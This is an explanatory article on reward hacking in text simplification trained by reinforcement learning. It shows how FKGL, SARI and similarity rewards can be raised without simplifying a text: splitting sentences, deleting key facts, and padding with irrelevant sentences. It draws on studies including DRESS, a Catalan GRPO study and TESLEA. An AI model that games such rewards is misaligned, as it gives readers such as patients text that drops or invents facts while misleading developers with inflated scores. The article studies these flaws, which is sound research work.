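# Reward hacking with readability and simplicity rewards: how text can score well while losing meaning

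## The scores, the reward and how a model can exploit them

Text simplification aims to make a text readable to more people while keeping its meaning. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the task this way and list readers who benefit, including children, non-native speakers and people with autism, aphasia or dyslexia. Writers simplify by replacing rare words with common ones, restructuring complex sentences and leaving things out. Readability and meaning conflict most when writers leave things out, because a cut usually makes a text quicker to read even when it removes something the reader needed.

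A language model can do this rewriting, and a developer can train it further with a reward. A program scores each rewrite, and training makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. No program measures understanding or meaning directly, so the score has to come from proxy metrics, which are measurable scores used in place of qualities that are hard to measure. For example, a school grade level computed from word and sentence length stands in for ease of reading. Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way that fails to serve, or works against, its designers' purpose.

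### Readability formulas

Three formulas recur in this work. In Flesch Reading Ease, a higher number means an easier text. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level (FKGL) turns the same two ratios into a US school grade, so here a lower number means an easier text:

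$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Automated Readability Index (ARI) is also a school grade, with characters where FKGL has syllables:

$$\text{ARI} = 0.50\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} - 21.43$$

All three scores use no other information, so shuffling the words within every sentence doesn't change them. They also don't depend on the source text or any human simplification of it, as *Text Simplification by Tagging* (2021) points out for FKGL. An easy text therefore scores just as well if it is about the wrong subject.

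*Automated Readability Index* (Smith and Senter, 1967) introduced ARI for US Air Force documents. Counters attached to an electric typewriter tallied keystrokes (including punctuation), words and sentences. Smith and Senter chose characters over syllables because people count syllables badly. When 65 college students counted the syllables in a passage that had 169, their average answer was about 161, with a standard deviation of 17.5, and their counts two weeks later correlated with the first ones at only 0.38. The formula's weights come from 24 schoolbooks, from first primers to seventh grade. Smith and Senter warned that ARI closely matches assigned grades only up to that level, so an ARI of 15 for a medical abstract is an extrapolation.

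FKGL was also derived from a narrow set of readers and texts. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) gave 531 US Navy personnel a standard reading test, then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. They used 18 passages in all. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 percent of the gaps. The formula's constants came from a regression on those 18 grades. Kincaid and colleagues estimated that readability formulas are accurate to within one grade level at best.

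Kincaid and colleagues granted that some rival military formulas, which used word difficulty alone, had an advantage when someone rewrites existing material, because an editor can easily cut sentences in two, while word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. They kept sentence length anyway because it helped to predict comprehension. In one variant of the Flesch formula, adding it raised the explained share of the variance from 41.6 to 57.6 percent. That choice seems right for grading manuals that nobody has edited to raise their scores, but in a training reward, sentence length is the easiest term to manipulate.

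### Scores for vocabulary and meaning

A word frequency score is the logarithm of how often a word occurs in a large body of text, used as a proxy for how familiar the word is. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, give counts from a collection of 5,088,721 words of school English, in which "people" occurs 7,989 times and "helplessness" 4 times, or about 1,570 and 0.8 times per million words. If we count per billion words to avoid negative numbers, the base-10 logarithms are 6.2 and 2.9. A text's score is the average over its words. Anderson and Davison use "helplessness" as an example against such scores, because a child who knows "help" can work it out, and most long, rare words in school English are built just as transparently. A score can also make a word seem easier than it is. "Divide" is a common word, but understanding it as a boundary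 between drainage basins takes some knowledge of river systems, and a frequency count doesn't separate the word's senses.

Embedding similarity stands in for sameness of meaning. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

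$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Designers can compare the output with the source or with a reference text, which is a human-written simplification. The choice matters because a reference text may already lack some of the source's content. In both cases, one number covers the whole text, so a missing detail may hardly change it.

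BERTScore works at a finer grain. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare individual tokens (words or pieces of words) by means of vectors that depend on context, so that a synonym can count as a match. Across the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, the score correlated better with human judgment than existing metrics did. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between token $i$ of the output, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the comparison text, which has $n$. In the notation of *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), precision, recall and their harmonic mean are

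$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j s_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall is better than precision for detecting content loss. An output that copies one clause of the source and drops the rest can have very high precision against the source, but its recall is lower because the dropped tokens have only poor matches in the output.

SARI is a score made for simplification. It needs the source, the output and at least one reference text, and it compares the words and short word sequences (n-grams, usually up to four words long) that the system added, kept and deleted with those in the reference:

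$$\text{SARI} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\text{Add}_n + \text{Keep}_n + \text{Delete}_n\right)$$

SARI gives credit for added words that the reference also has, kept words that the reference also kept, and deleted words that the reference also lacks. *SiTSE* (2024), a study of simplification in Sinhala, scores deletions on precision only, on the grounds that deleting too much hurts readability far more than deleting too little. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) combines precision and recall for all three operations. It also reports that cutting the last 20 percent of the words from each original sentence gets a high score, because the result has a good balance of kept and deleted words. This should concern anyone who wants to train on SARI.

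### Training by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next word given the source text and the words so far. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a source text and samples a rewrite, drawing each word at random according to its current probabilities.
2. The scoring program computes a reward $r$ for the finished rewrite.
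3. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward to expect for this source.
4. If $r$ exceeds $b$, the algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the words of this rewrite become more probable. If $r$ falls short, they become less probable.

In symbols, for a source $x$, a rewrite $y$ and a policy $P_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, the weights move in the direction

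$$\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\,(r - b)$$

The reward applies to the whole rewrite. If a rewrite makes a good word swap but also drops a warning, and its total reward is above the baseline, the update makes both changes more likely.

The common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline and how much they let the model change in one update. In self-critical training, the baseline is the score of the rewrite the model produces by taking the most probable word at every step, and a sampled rewrite gains probability only if it beats that score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. It also caps the benefit from changing any word's probability by more than a small fraction in one update, which keeps a lucky high score from changing the model too much. Group relative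 policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't need the second network. It samples a group of rewrites for the same source and compares each one's score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the spread of the group's scores.

Many systems add a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler. It is a deduction from the reward that grows as the trained model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model:

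$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the starting model to raise its score. The penalty helps prevent gibberish, which the starting model would almost never write, but it does little to prevent a fluent sentence that leaves out a fact, because the starting model gives such sentences fairly high probability.

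### A composite reward, scored by hand

A composite reward joins several scores into one. The simplest version is a weighted sum, here with a minus sign on FKGL because a low grade is good:

$$r(x,y) = -w_1\,\text{FKGL}(y) + w_2\,\text{Freq}(y) + w_3\cos(x,y)$$

The weights determine how much similarity the text can lose for each one-grade improvement in readability without lowering the total reward.

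For example, the sentence "Obstructive sleep apnea causes intermittent hypoxia, increasing cardiovascular risk" has 9 words and 27 syllables, so its FKGL is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 3 − 15.59 = 23.3. It is shortened from a jargon-heavy answer that *RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses as an illustration. A faithful simplification might be: "In sleep apnea, your throat keeps closing as you sleep. Each time, your body runs low on oxygen. This makes heart and blood vessel disease more likely." This version has 27 words, 3 sentences and 36 syllables, so its FKGL is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1.33 − 15.59 = 3.7. Both versions average nine words per sentence, so the drop of almost twenty grades comes entirely from shorter words. The simplification is also three times as long as the original, because it has to explain "intermittent hypoxia".

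The word-frequency values used here are round, illustrative numbers, not corpus counts: 3 for technical words such as "hypoxia", 5 for ordinary words such as "heart", and 7 for small grammatical words such as "on". With these values, the source averages 3.89 and the simplification 5.67. The totals below use $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 1$ and leave out similarity for now. The last row is an invented sentence that keeps almost nothing of the source, and ARI counts only letters.

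| Text | Words | FKGL | ARI | Frequency | Reward without similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence | 9 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 3.89 | 1.56 |
| Faithful simplification | 27 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 5.67 | 5.30 |
| "It is bad for you." | 5 | −1.8 | −6.7 | 6.60 | 6.78 |

Without the similarity term, the empty sentence scores 1.48 points higher than the faithful version. With $w_3 = 1$, the similarity term can seldom make up that difference, because cosine similarity is at most 1 and rarely falls below zero for ordinary texts. With $w_3 = 5$, the faithful version needs a cosine similarity 0.30 higher than the empty one's. A good encoder would probably produce that gap for a sentence this bare. The gap would be much smaller for a version that keeps the topic and drops only the oxygen, so the similarity term would protect much less against that kind of omission.

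### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking occurs when the reward goes up but the purpose behind it fails. A low reading grade alone does not qualify, and neither does a bad output that scores badly. There is also a formal definition of a hackable reward, based on how two rewards rank the same policies. The term does not imply that the model intends anything. The update rule strengthens whatever scored well, so if dropping a clause scored well, the model drops more clauses. An exploit is only plausible until someone confirms it with a held-out measure, meaning a score or test that played no part in training.

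This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure of some quality tends to stop tracking that quality once it becomes the target. *CompLex* (2020), a paper on predicting which words readers find complex, warns that systems optimised for SARI may do well on the metric but not in human evaluation.

Human editors revised texts to improve their readability scores long before anyone trained a model on such scores. Readability formulas were originally meant to grade existing books. Vogel and Washburne's 1928 formula, which Anderson and Davison give as an early example, was based on 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked and on those children's reading scores. Later specialists warned against using formulas to revise texts. According to Anderson and Davison, publishers under pressure to lower a text's grade level ignored these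 warnings and split sentences and swapped words, hoping this would make the text easier to understand.

Rewriting a text to score better on a readability formula often did not make it easier to understand. Anderson and Davison argue that long sentences and rare words correlate with difficulty but don't cause much of it. A text full of unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar subject, which is what makes it hard to understand. Splitting a sentence can even make it harder to follow, because the word that joined the clauses tends to be dropped. In "I moved the switch. The lights went off." it is unclear whether moving the switch turned the lights off or was an attempt to turn them back on. Joining the two sentences with "because" would make this clear, but the result would be a longer sentence.

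Two of the experiments they review bear directly on using readability formulas as targets. In Charrow and Charrow's 1979 study of jury instructions, one set of revisions used simpler words and shorter sentences to lower the readability score. People recalled these no better than the originals, and in some cases worse. Another set clarified the structure and main points while keeping about the same readability level, and recall improved significantly. In 1984, Beck and colleagues revised two children's stories by clearing up vague pronouns and spelling out connections. Third-graders remembered the central elements better, although the revisions raised the reading level by a full grade. So a revision can improve a text's readability score while making the text harder to understand, or do the reverse. Neither experiment shows that the formulas are useless for grading unrevised text, which is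 what they were designed to do.

### An early reinforcement learning system

Zhang and Lapata's 2017 system, DRESS, brought reinforcement learning to sentence simplification. They wanted to solve the problem of copying. Their training data came from Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors had rewritten for children. In that data, 73 percent of the words in the simplified sentences came straight from the source, and a model trained to imitate those sentences mostly repeated its input.

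Their reward was a weighted sum of SARI (weight 1), cosine similarity between source and output (0.25) and a fluency score from a language model trained on simple sentences (0.5). Because their reference texts were noisy, nine tenths of the SARI part came from a reversed version that swapped the output and the reference. They first trained the model by imitation, then gradually introduced reinforcement learning from the end of each sentence. Imitation initially still covered the first 24 tokens, then three fewer after every two passes through the data. They used no KL penalty, and they used FKGL only for evaluation, not in the reward.

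The figures below are for Newsela. "Hybrid" is an older system that analyses sentence structure to decide what to split and delete, without reinforcement learning. The last two columns show average human ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

| System | FKGL | SARI | Length in tokens | Deletions | Substitutions | Meaning kept | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.11 | 24.12 | 17.0 | 5.96 | 1.69 | 2.99 | 2.56 |
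| DRESS | 4.13 | 27.37 | 14.2 | 8.53 | 1.37 | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| Hybrid | 4.01 | 30.00 | 12.4 | 10.19 | 0.12 | 2.51 | 2.99 |
| Human editors | – | – | 12.7 | 10.26 | 3.44 | 2.81 | 3.42 |

Zhang and Lapata remark that reinforcement learning encourages deletion, and the table shows that deletions per sentence rose from 5.96 to 8.53. Substitutions, where a simpler word replaces a harder one, fell. The human editors deleted even more than DRESS but also substituted more than twice as often, so training brought the model closer to the editors in how much it deleted but further from them in how often it substituted.

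Raters found the output simpler, and their scores for kept meaning hardly moved, so this is not a demonstrated case of reward hacking. Those meaning scores are crude, though, since the editors' own versions got only 2.81, and a rater who marks down every omission cannot separate a sensible cut from a harmful one. One printed example shows what a harmful cut might look like. The source quotes a man named Barnett on people stuck in the past, and adds that he had been president of Columbia Records before joining Capitol. DRESS kept Columbia and dropped Capitol, the company he was talking about, judging by the editors' version.

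Hybrid's results are more alarming. It had the best SARI and the lowest reading grade of the automatic systems, but raters ranked it last for both preserving meaning and fluency, with a fluency score of 2.70. One of its outputs reads "one hitch the purpose is to develop citizens". This was not reward hacking, because nobody had trained Hybrid by reinforcement learning on either score. But it shows that text can get top marks on both scores and poor marks from readers, so a model trained to maximize those scores could learn to produce such text.

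By 2025 developers were including reading grade in the reward. In work on answers to patients' health questions, Qiu and colleagues used GRPO to train language models on a reward that subtracts points for distance from a sixth-grade FKGL and for the share of professional medical terms. Because the target is grade six rather than the lowest possible grade, a string of tiny sentences at grade −2 would lose points. Readability scores improved substantially, but accuracy often fell, which Qiu and colleagues attributed to over-simplification. They measured accuracy by having another model answer multiple-choice questions with the generated text as its reference document.

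## Raising one score without simplifying the text

Anyone can test how easily a readability score changes by making a mechanical edit to a finished text and scoring it again, without training a model. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, did this to the outputs of five simplification systems. They argue that researchers should stop using FKGL to evaluate simplification, because edits that help no reader can easily lower it. A Catalan study from September 2026 encountered a similar problem with SARI, though in that case the useless edit was adding text.

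### Full stops and the reading grade

Take a sentence of 20 words and 30 syllables. Its FKGL is

$$0.39 \times 20 + 11.8 \times \frac{30}{20} - 15.59 = 9.9$$

Now put a full stop in the middle. The words and syllables stay the same, but the average sentence is half as long:

$$0.39 \times 10 + 11.8 \times \frac{30}{20} - 15.59 = 6.0$$

The text has become almost four school grades easier without a single change of wording. Four pieces of five words each would score 4.1.

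Tanprasert and Kauchak tried six such edits on the outputs that Zhang and Lapata had compared on Newsela, including those of DRESS and Hybrid. They edited between 10 and 100 percent of each system's sentences, chosen at random, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. They computed FKGL, SARI and BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of the output's n-grams also occur in the reference text. The table shows their results for Dress-Ls, a variant of DRESS, with every sentence edited.

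| Edit | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Insert a full stop at a random place | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Insert "the" at a random place | 5.19 | 0.199 | 0.362 |
| Replace the longest word with "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Replace a random word with a full stop | 1.44 | 0.198 | 0.360 |
| Replace a random word with "the" | 4.70 | 0.199 | 0.361 |
| Insert a full stop and replace the longest word | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

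BLEU falls noticeably, though much less than FKGL, and SARI barely moves. Even a few edits can change which system looks best. Hybrid had the lowest FKGL of the unedited outputs, at 4.78. Adding a randomly placed full stop to one sentence out of ten brings Dress-Ls down to 4.54. It still has the best BLEU and SARI, so it would lead on all three metrics.

Replacing the longest word can also remove content, because that word often carries the information. In the sleep apnea sentence scored by hand earlier, the longest word is "cardiovascular". Replacing it gives "increasing the risk", which reads well and lowers the grade from 23.3 to 16.8, but the reader no longer learns what the risk is.

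Some of the FKGL figures are slightly off. As "the" is added to more sentences, the grade drifts down to 4.89 at 60 percent and then jumps to 5.26 at 70 percent, as would happen if the program rounded the average sentence length down to a whole number. Adding full stops lowers the grade by 3.6, although halving sentences of 14.4 words should lower it by only 2.8. The program probably counted each added stop as a word without syllables. The argument still holds, because the unrounded formula, applied to the average sentence lengths and syllable counts that Tanprasert and Kauchak report, gives Dress-Ls with stops added to a tenth of its sentences a lower grade than unedited Hybrid, about 4.7 against 4.9.

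"Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric" recommends reporting the parts of the FKGL formula separately, along with the share of sentences that a system splits. For example, the Hybrid system split no sentences, so it must have shortened them by deleting words. FKGL alone can't distinguish such deletion from careful splitting.

Human ratings provide little evidence that FKGL measures overall simplicity. In *LENS*, which trains a new metric on human ratings, Maddela, Dou and colleagues (2022) report correlations between FKGL and rated simplicity of 0.001 on one older set of ratings and −0.051 on another. On their own newer set the correlation is −0.356, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether they reversed the scale so that a low grade counts as good. *Document-Level Text Simplification* (2021) tested several metrics on 100 articles and found that FKGL agreed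 best with ratings of how simple the phrases and sentence structures were, but did not correlate with ratings of the articles' overall simplicity.

Researchers still use FKGL. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) includes it among four evaluation metrics, and so does *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), with the caveat that none of its metrics adequately measures factual fidelity. Using FKGL for evaluation does limited harm, since Tanprasert and Kauchak demonstrated a flaw in the metric without training a system to insert full stops. A model could plausibly learn to exploit that flaw.

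### What SARI misses

Tanprasert and Kauchak warn against concluding from SARI's steadiness in the table that it is hard to exploit, because they designed their edits to move FKGL. Their breakdown of the score gives another reason for caution. On the unedited Dress-Ls output, the delete part averages 0.98, the keep part 0.07 and the add part 0.03. About nine tenths of the total comes from deletions, and none of the six edits restores words that the system had deleted. Inserting "the" raises the add part's single-word score from 0.038 to 0.052, because the reference is likely to contain "the", but the scores for longer n-grams fall and roughly cancel the gain.

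Damaging an exact copy of the source text can raise its SARI score. Maddela and colleagues dropped 10 percent of the words, scrambled 5 percent of them, or inserted a full stop in the middle, and all three versions scored higher than the intact copy. An exact copy deletes nothing, so it gets no credit for deletion. Scrambling words or inserting a full stop breaks up some of the source's n-grams, which then count as deleted.

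The truncation test in *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* supports the same conclusion. On 25 of its 27 datasets, cutting off the last fifth of each sentence scored higher than copying the sentence whole. On ASSET, an English dataset, truncation scored 29.7 and copying scored 20.7. On a Basque dataset, truncation scored 32.6, almost as high as the 32.8 scored by a model trained on simplifications in many languages.

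The choice of software also affects SARI scores. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, note that a widely available implementation gives significantly different scores from the original on some passages. Differences in computation may also explain a reversal in the Newsela results. Zhang and Lapata's scores put Hybrid ahead of DRESS, but Tanprasert and Kauchak, scoring outputs from the same systems, got 34.7 for Hybrid and about 36.2 for DRESS. A model trained on one version of the score could therefore learn something different from a model trained on another.

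The original evidence for SARI came from a narrow test. According to *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia, 2021), crowd workers counted successful paraphrases in 372 outputs from four systems, three of which were very similar, and agreed with each other only slightly. Alva-Manchego and colleagues instead collected ratings of overall simplicity for outputs that might also split sentences or delete information. These ratings had low to moderate correlations with the metrics designed for simplification. They recommend first checking with BERTScore that an output is of high quality, and only then using SARI to measure the gain in simplicity. In Ondov and colleagues' biomedical task, metrics that rely on reference texts generally did not correlate well with expert judgments.

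In *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023), however, SARI correlated with people's reading comprehension of simplified texts better than any other metric examined. Its add component alone had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.72. Testing comprehension is better than asking raters for an impression, so this result supports using SARI to compare finished systems. But Goodhart's law still applies once SARI becomes a training target.

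SARI is still the field's usual metric. *SimpCue* (2026) uses it as the primary metric but warns that a valid simplification may differ from a single reference. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) uses an approximation of SARI's keep and delete parts to choose among several candidate outputs. Choosing the best-scoring candidate favours outputs that exploit the score, even without training.

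### Surplus text in the Catalan study

In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) included SARI in their reward, although they were aware of these criticisms. They chose it because it can be computed in any language and they knew of no simplification metric for Catalan that works without references. They used GRPO to train IberianLLM, a seven-billion-parameter model, on ASSET, which has 2,000 sentences with ten crowdsourced simplifications each. They trained one version on the English original and two others on machine translations into Catalan and Spanish.

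Before this training, the model often failed to produce an end-of-text marker and kept writing until it reached the length limit. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues noticed that these outputs often got a higher SARI score than the same outputs with the surplus text removed.

Surplus text can raise two of SARI's three parts, add and keep. The add part can rise because a longer output has more chances to contain words that the reference added. The keep part can rise if the surplus repeats source words that the reference kept and the output had dropped. The third part, delete, falls if the surplus brings back source words that the reference left out, but that loss can be smaller than the gains. Irrelevant words lower the precision of the add part, so padding doesn't raise the score indefinitely.

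An invented example shows the effect with plainly worthless text. The source is "The physician administered the medication intravenously" and the reference is "The doctor gave the medicine through a vein". A model writes "The doctor administered the medication", then adds "He gave a talk." The table counts each distinct word or n-gram once, ignores punctuation and scores deletions on precision.

| Part of SARI | Without the extra sentence | With it |
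|---|---|---|
| Add, single words | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Add, two-word sequences | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Keep, single words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Delete, all lengths | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SARI, out of 100 | 41.7 | 43.3 |

The remaining parts are zero in both cases. The gain comes from "gave" and "a", which happen to occur in the reference. The output still omits that the medicine went into a vein, and it now includes a talk that never took place.

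### Penalties for copying and length

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues added two penalties to keep the model from learning such behaviour. Write $X$ for the source, $Y$ for the output and $Z$ for the reference. The copy penalty is

$$P_{\text{copy}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } Y = X \text{ and } Y \neq Z \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The length penalty depends on the surplus $\Delta L$, the number of words by which the output exceeds the reference, and on the reference's length $L_{\text{ref}}$:

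$$P_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta L \le 5 \\ \exp\left(-4\,\dfrac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right) & \text{if } \Delta L > 5\end{cases}$$

The full reward is

$$R = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{SARI}}{100} - P_{\text{copy}}\right) \cdot P_{\text{len}}$$

An exact copy of the source gets no reward unless its SARI is above 50. This penalty applies only to exact copies, so the model can avoid it by changing one word. Only SARI's low scores for near-copies then discourage the model from copying.

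For a 20-word reference, the length penalty works out as follows:

| Surplus words | Multiplier | Reward if SARI is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | exp(−1.2) = 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | exp(−2) = 0.14 | 0.07 |

The multiplier drops abruptly past the threshold, so the first five surplus words have no effect and the sixth cuts the reward by 70 percent. This is very effective against outputs that run on to the length limit, because their reward is almost zero, but a stray ending of a few words can escape the penalty. Outputs much shorter than the reference aren't penalized for length, so only SARI discourages excessive cutting.

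### What the training changed

The model learned to avoid the length penalty during training on English ASSET. The share of samples that triggered it fell from almost 50 percent at the start to between 0 and 5 percent by the end, counted over windows of 50 outputs. SARI rose quickly over roughly the first 10,000 steps and then levelled off.

Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues then tested all versions in Catalan on part of the translated ASSET and on 304 sentence pairs from iDEM, a collection of simplifications edited by experts.

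| Training data | SARI on Catalan ASSET | SARI on iDEM |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.75 | 43.31 |
| English ASSET | 50.41 | 44.50 |
| Catalan translation | 50.42 | 42.82 |
| Spanish translation | 49.77 | 42.47 |

The ASSET gains are less trustworthy, because the same source sentence could appear in both the training and test data with different references. On iDEM, only the model trained on English improved significantly, by 1.19 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 2.20. That interval reflects variation among the test sentences. Each version was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

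The comparison may understate the improvement. If the original model's outputs still contained surplus text during testing, that text could have inflated its SARI of 43.31. The larger problem is that SARI was both the main part of the reward and the only quality score in the test. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues did not have human readers check whether the simplifications preserved the original meaning, or report any other held-out measure of meaning. The results therefore show that the penalties coincided with the end of the run-on text, but not that the new outputs are better simplifications.

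The extra text came from a flaw the model already had. Because that text raised the scores, training on SARI without the length penalty could have reinforced the flaw. It plausibly would have, but the study did not test this.

Cutting a text into pieces improves FKGL and padding it can improve SARI, even though neither edit is useful. Combining the two metrics in one reward doesn't prevent this, because adding a short irrelevant sentence can improve both scores. In the example about the doctor, adding "He gave a talk." raises SARI from 41.7 to 43.3. It also lowers FKGL from 14.7 to 7.1, because the sentence is short and has only one-syllable words. The length penalty wouldn't apply, since the padded output is only one word longer than the reference.

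## TESLEA: three rewards added together for medical summaries

TESLEA rewrites abstracts of medical reviews in plainer language. Its reward is the sum of scores for reading grade, word frequency and embedding similarity, the same three kinds of score as in the composite reward worked out by hand earlier. Phatak, Savage and colleagues (2022), in *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)*, believe it was the first use of reinforcement learning to simplify medical text. TESLEA's outputs are so short that the model may have dropped content to gain readability, but the evidence that the rewards made them short is weak.

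The texts come from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Each review has a technical abstract and a plain-language summary, both written by people. Devaraj, Marshall and colleagues turned these into a dataset of 4,459 pairs in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021). Phatak and colleagues trained on 3,568 pairs, used 411 to choose settings and tested on the remaining 480.

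Phatak and colleagues started with BART, a language model that reads a whole text before it writes a new one. Their copy had already been trained to summarise news on XSum, a collection of articles with one-sentence summaries. They then trained it to imitate the Cochrane summaries for ten passes through the data. For another thirty passes, they combined self-critical reinforcement learning (weight 0.95) with more imitation (weight 0.05). They used no KL penalty, so only the small imitation term and the similarity reward pulled the model towards human-written text.

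### How each reward works

Write $x$ for the technical abstract, $y$ for the model's output and $z$ for the human summary. The algorithms appear in full in a master's thesis by the article's first author, Phatak (2023), in *Medical Text Simplification*, which also reports that all three rewards had equal weight. Apart from a constant factor, the total is

$$r = \cos(y,z) + \frac{\text{FKGL}(z) - \text{FKGL}(y)}{\text{FKGL}(z)} + L(x,y)$$

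The similarity reward compares the output with the human summary, using vectors from BioSentVec, an encoder trained on medical documents. It doesn't use the source abstract, so if the abstract mentions a side effect that the human summary leaves out, this reward doesn't encourage the model to keep it. Some of these omissions are deliberate. According to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, Cochrane's plain-language summaries remove confidence intervals, risk ratios and p-values but keep the numbers of participants and studies. Lay readers may not miss the p-values, but the reward also does nothing to preserve other details that a summary's author happened to leave out.

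The reading-grade reward is zero when the output has the same FKGL as the human summary, and it rises as the output gets easier. If the human summary is at grade 13, each grade below that adds about 0.08. The reward keeps rising however far the output falls below the human's level, whereas Qiu and colleagues' reward for health answers stops rising at the sixth grade.

The standard FKGL formula uses the coefficients 0.39 and 11.8, but the article prints 0.38 and 1.8, and the thesis prints 0.38 and 11.8. We can't tell from either version what the program computed. The difference matters mostly to anyone rebuilding the reward from the article. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a standard FKGL of 12.3, but the article's formula gives −4.9. If the human summary's grade is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the reward, so harder text would score better.

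The frequency reward $L$, which Phatak and colleagues took from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues' *Keep it Simple* (2021), looks only at words that the model inserted or deleted. Let $\Delta$ be the average log frequency of the inserted words minus that of the deleted words. In the original version,

$$L = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\Delta - 0.4|}{0.4}\right)$$

The reward peaks when the new words are moderately more common than the old ones and falls to zero when $\Delta$ reaches 0.8, so the model can't keep raising it by choosing ever more common words. Phatak's thesis prints the formula without the absolute value or the lower limit, which would favour rarer words, although the article describes a score between 0 and 1. Whichever version ran, the reward doesn't distinguish between replacing a hard word and dropping it. Deleting a whole sentence of rare terms makes the deleted words rarer on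 average, so $\Delta$ rises just as it would if the model had found easier words for the same content.

Because the three rewards are added, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. TESLEA's outputs averaged grade 11.84, while those of a BART model trained only to imitate the summaries averaged 13.45. With human summaries at grade 13.11, that difference adds about 0.12 to the reward, so the cosine similarity could fall by the same amount and leave the total unchanged. Phatak and colleagues don't report the similarity or frequency reward for the finished outputs, so we don't know whether the gain in readability offset a loss in either one.

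### Grade and length

The table combines results from the article and the thesis. The first two columns cover the test set, and the last two cover a random sample of 50 items. BART-UL is Devaraj and colleagues' model, which learned by imitation with a penalty for producing words typical of technical abstracts.

| Text | FKGL | ARI | Tokens, sample | FKGL, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical abstracts | 14.42 | 15.58 | 498 | 14.37 |
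| Human summaries | 13.11 | 15.08 | 270 | 12.77 |
| BART, imitation only | 13.45 | 15.32 | 144 | 12.58 |
| BART-UL | 11.97 | 13.73 | 145 | 12.66 |
| TESLEA | 11.84 | 13.82 | 131 | 12.34 |

TESLEA has the lowest FKGL, which Phatak and colleagues attribute to training on it. They also describe its text as more readable than the human summaries, but FKGL can't support that claim because it was part of the model's reward. ARI was not in the reward, and TESLEA scores more than a grade lower on it than the human summaries, while the original abstracts and the human summaries differ by only half a grade. This is weak evidence that TESLEA's text is more readable, because ARI also depends on sentence and word length. BART-UL does slightly better on ARI than TESLEA.

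Even the lowest of these grade levels corresponds to the last years of American high school. *Health Text Simplification*, a later study discussed below, cites recommendations from the American Medical Association and the National Institutes of Health that patient materials be written at a sixth-grade level or lower.

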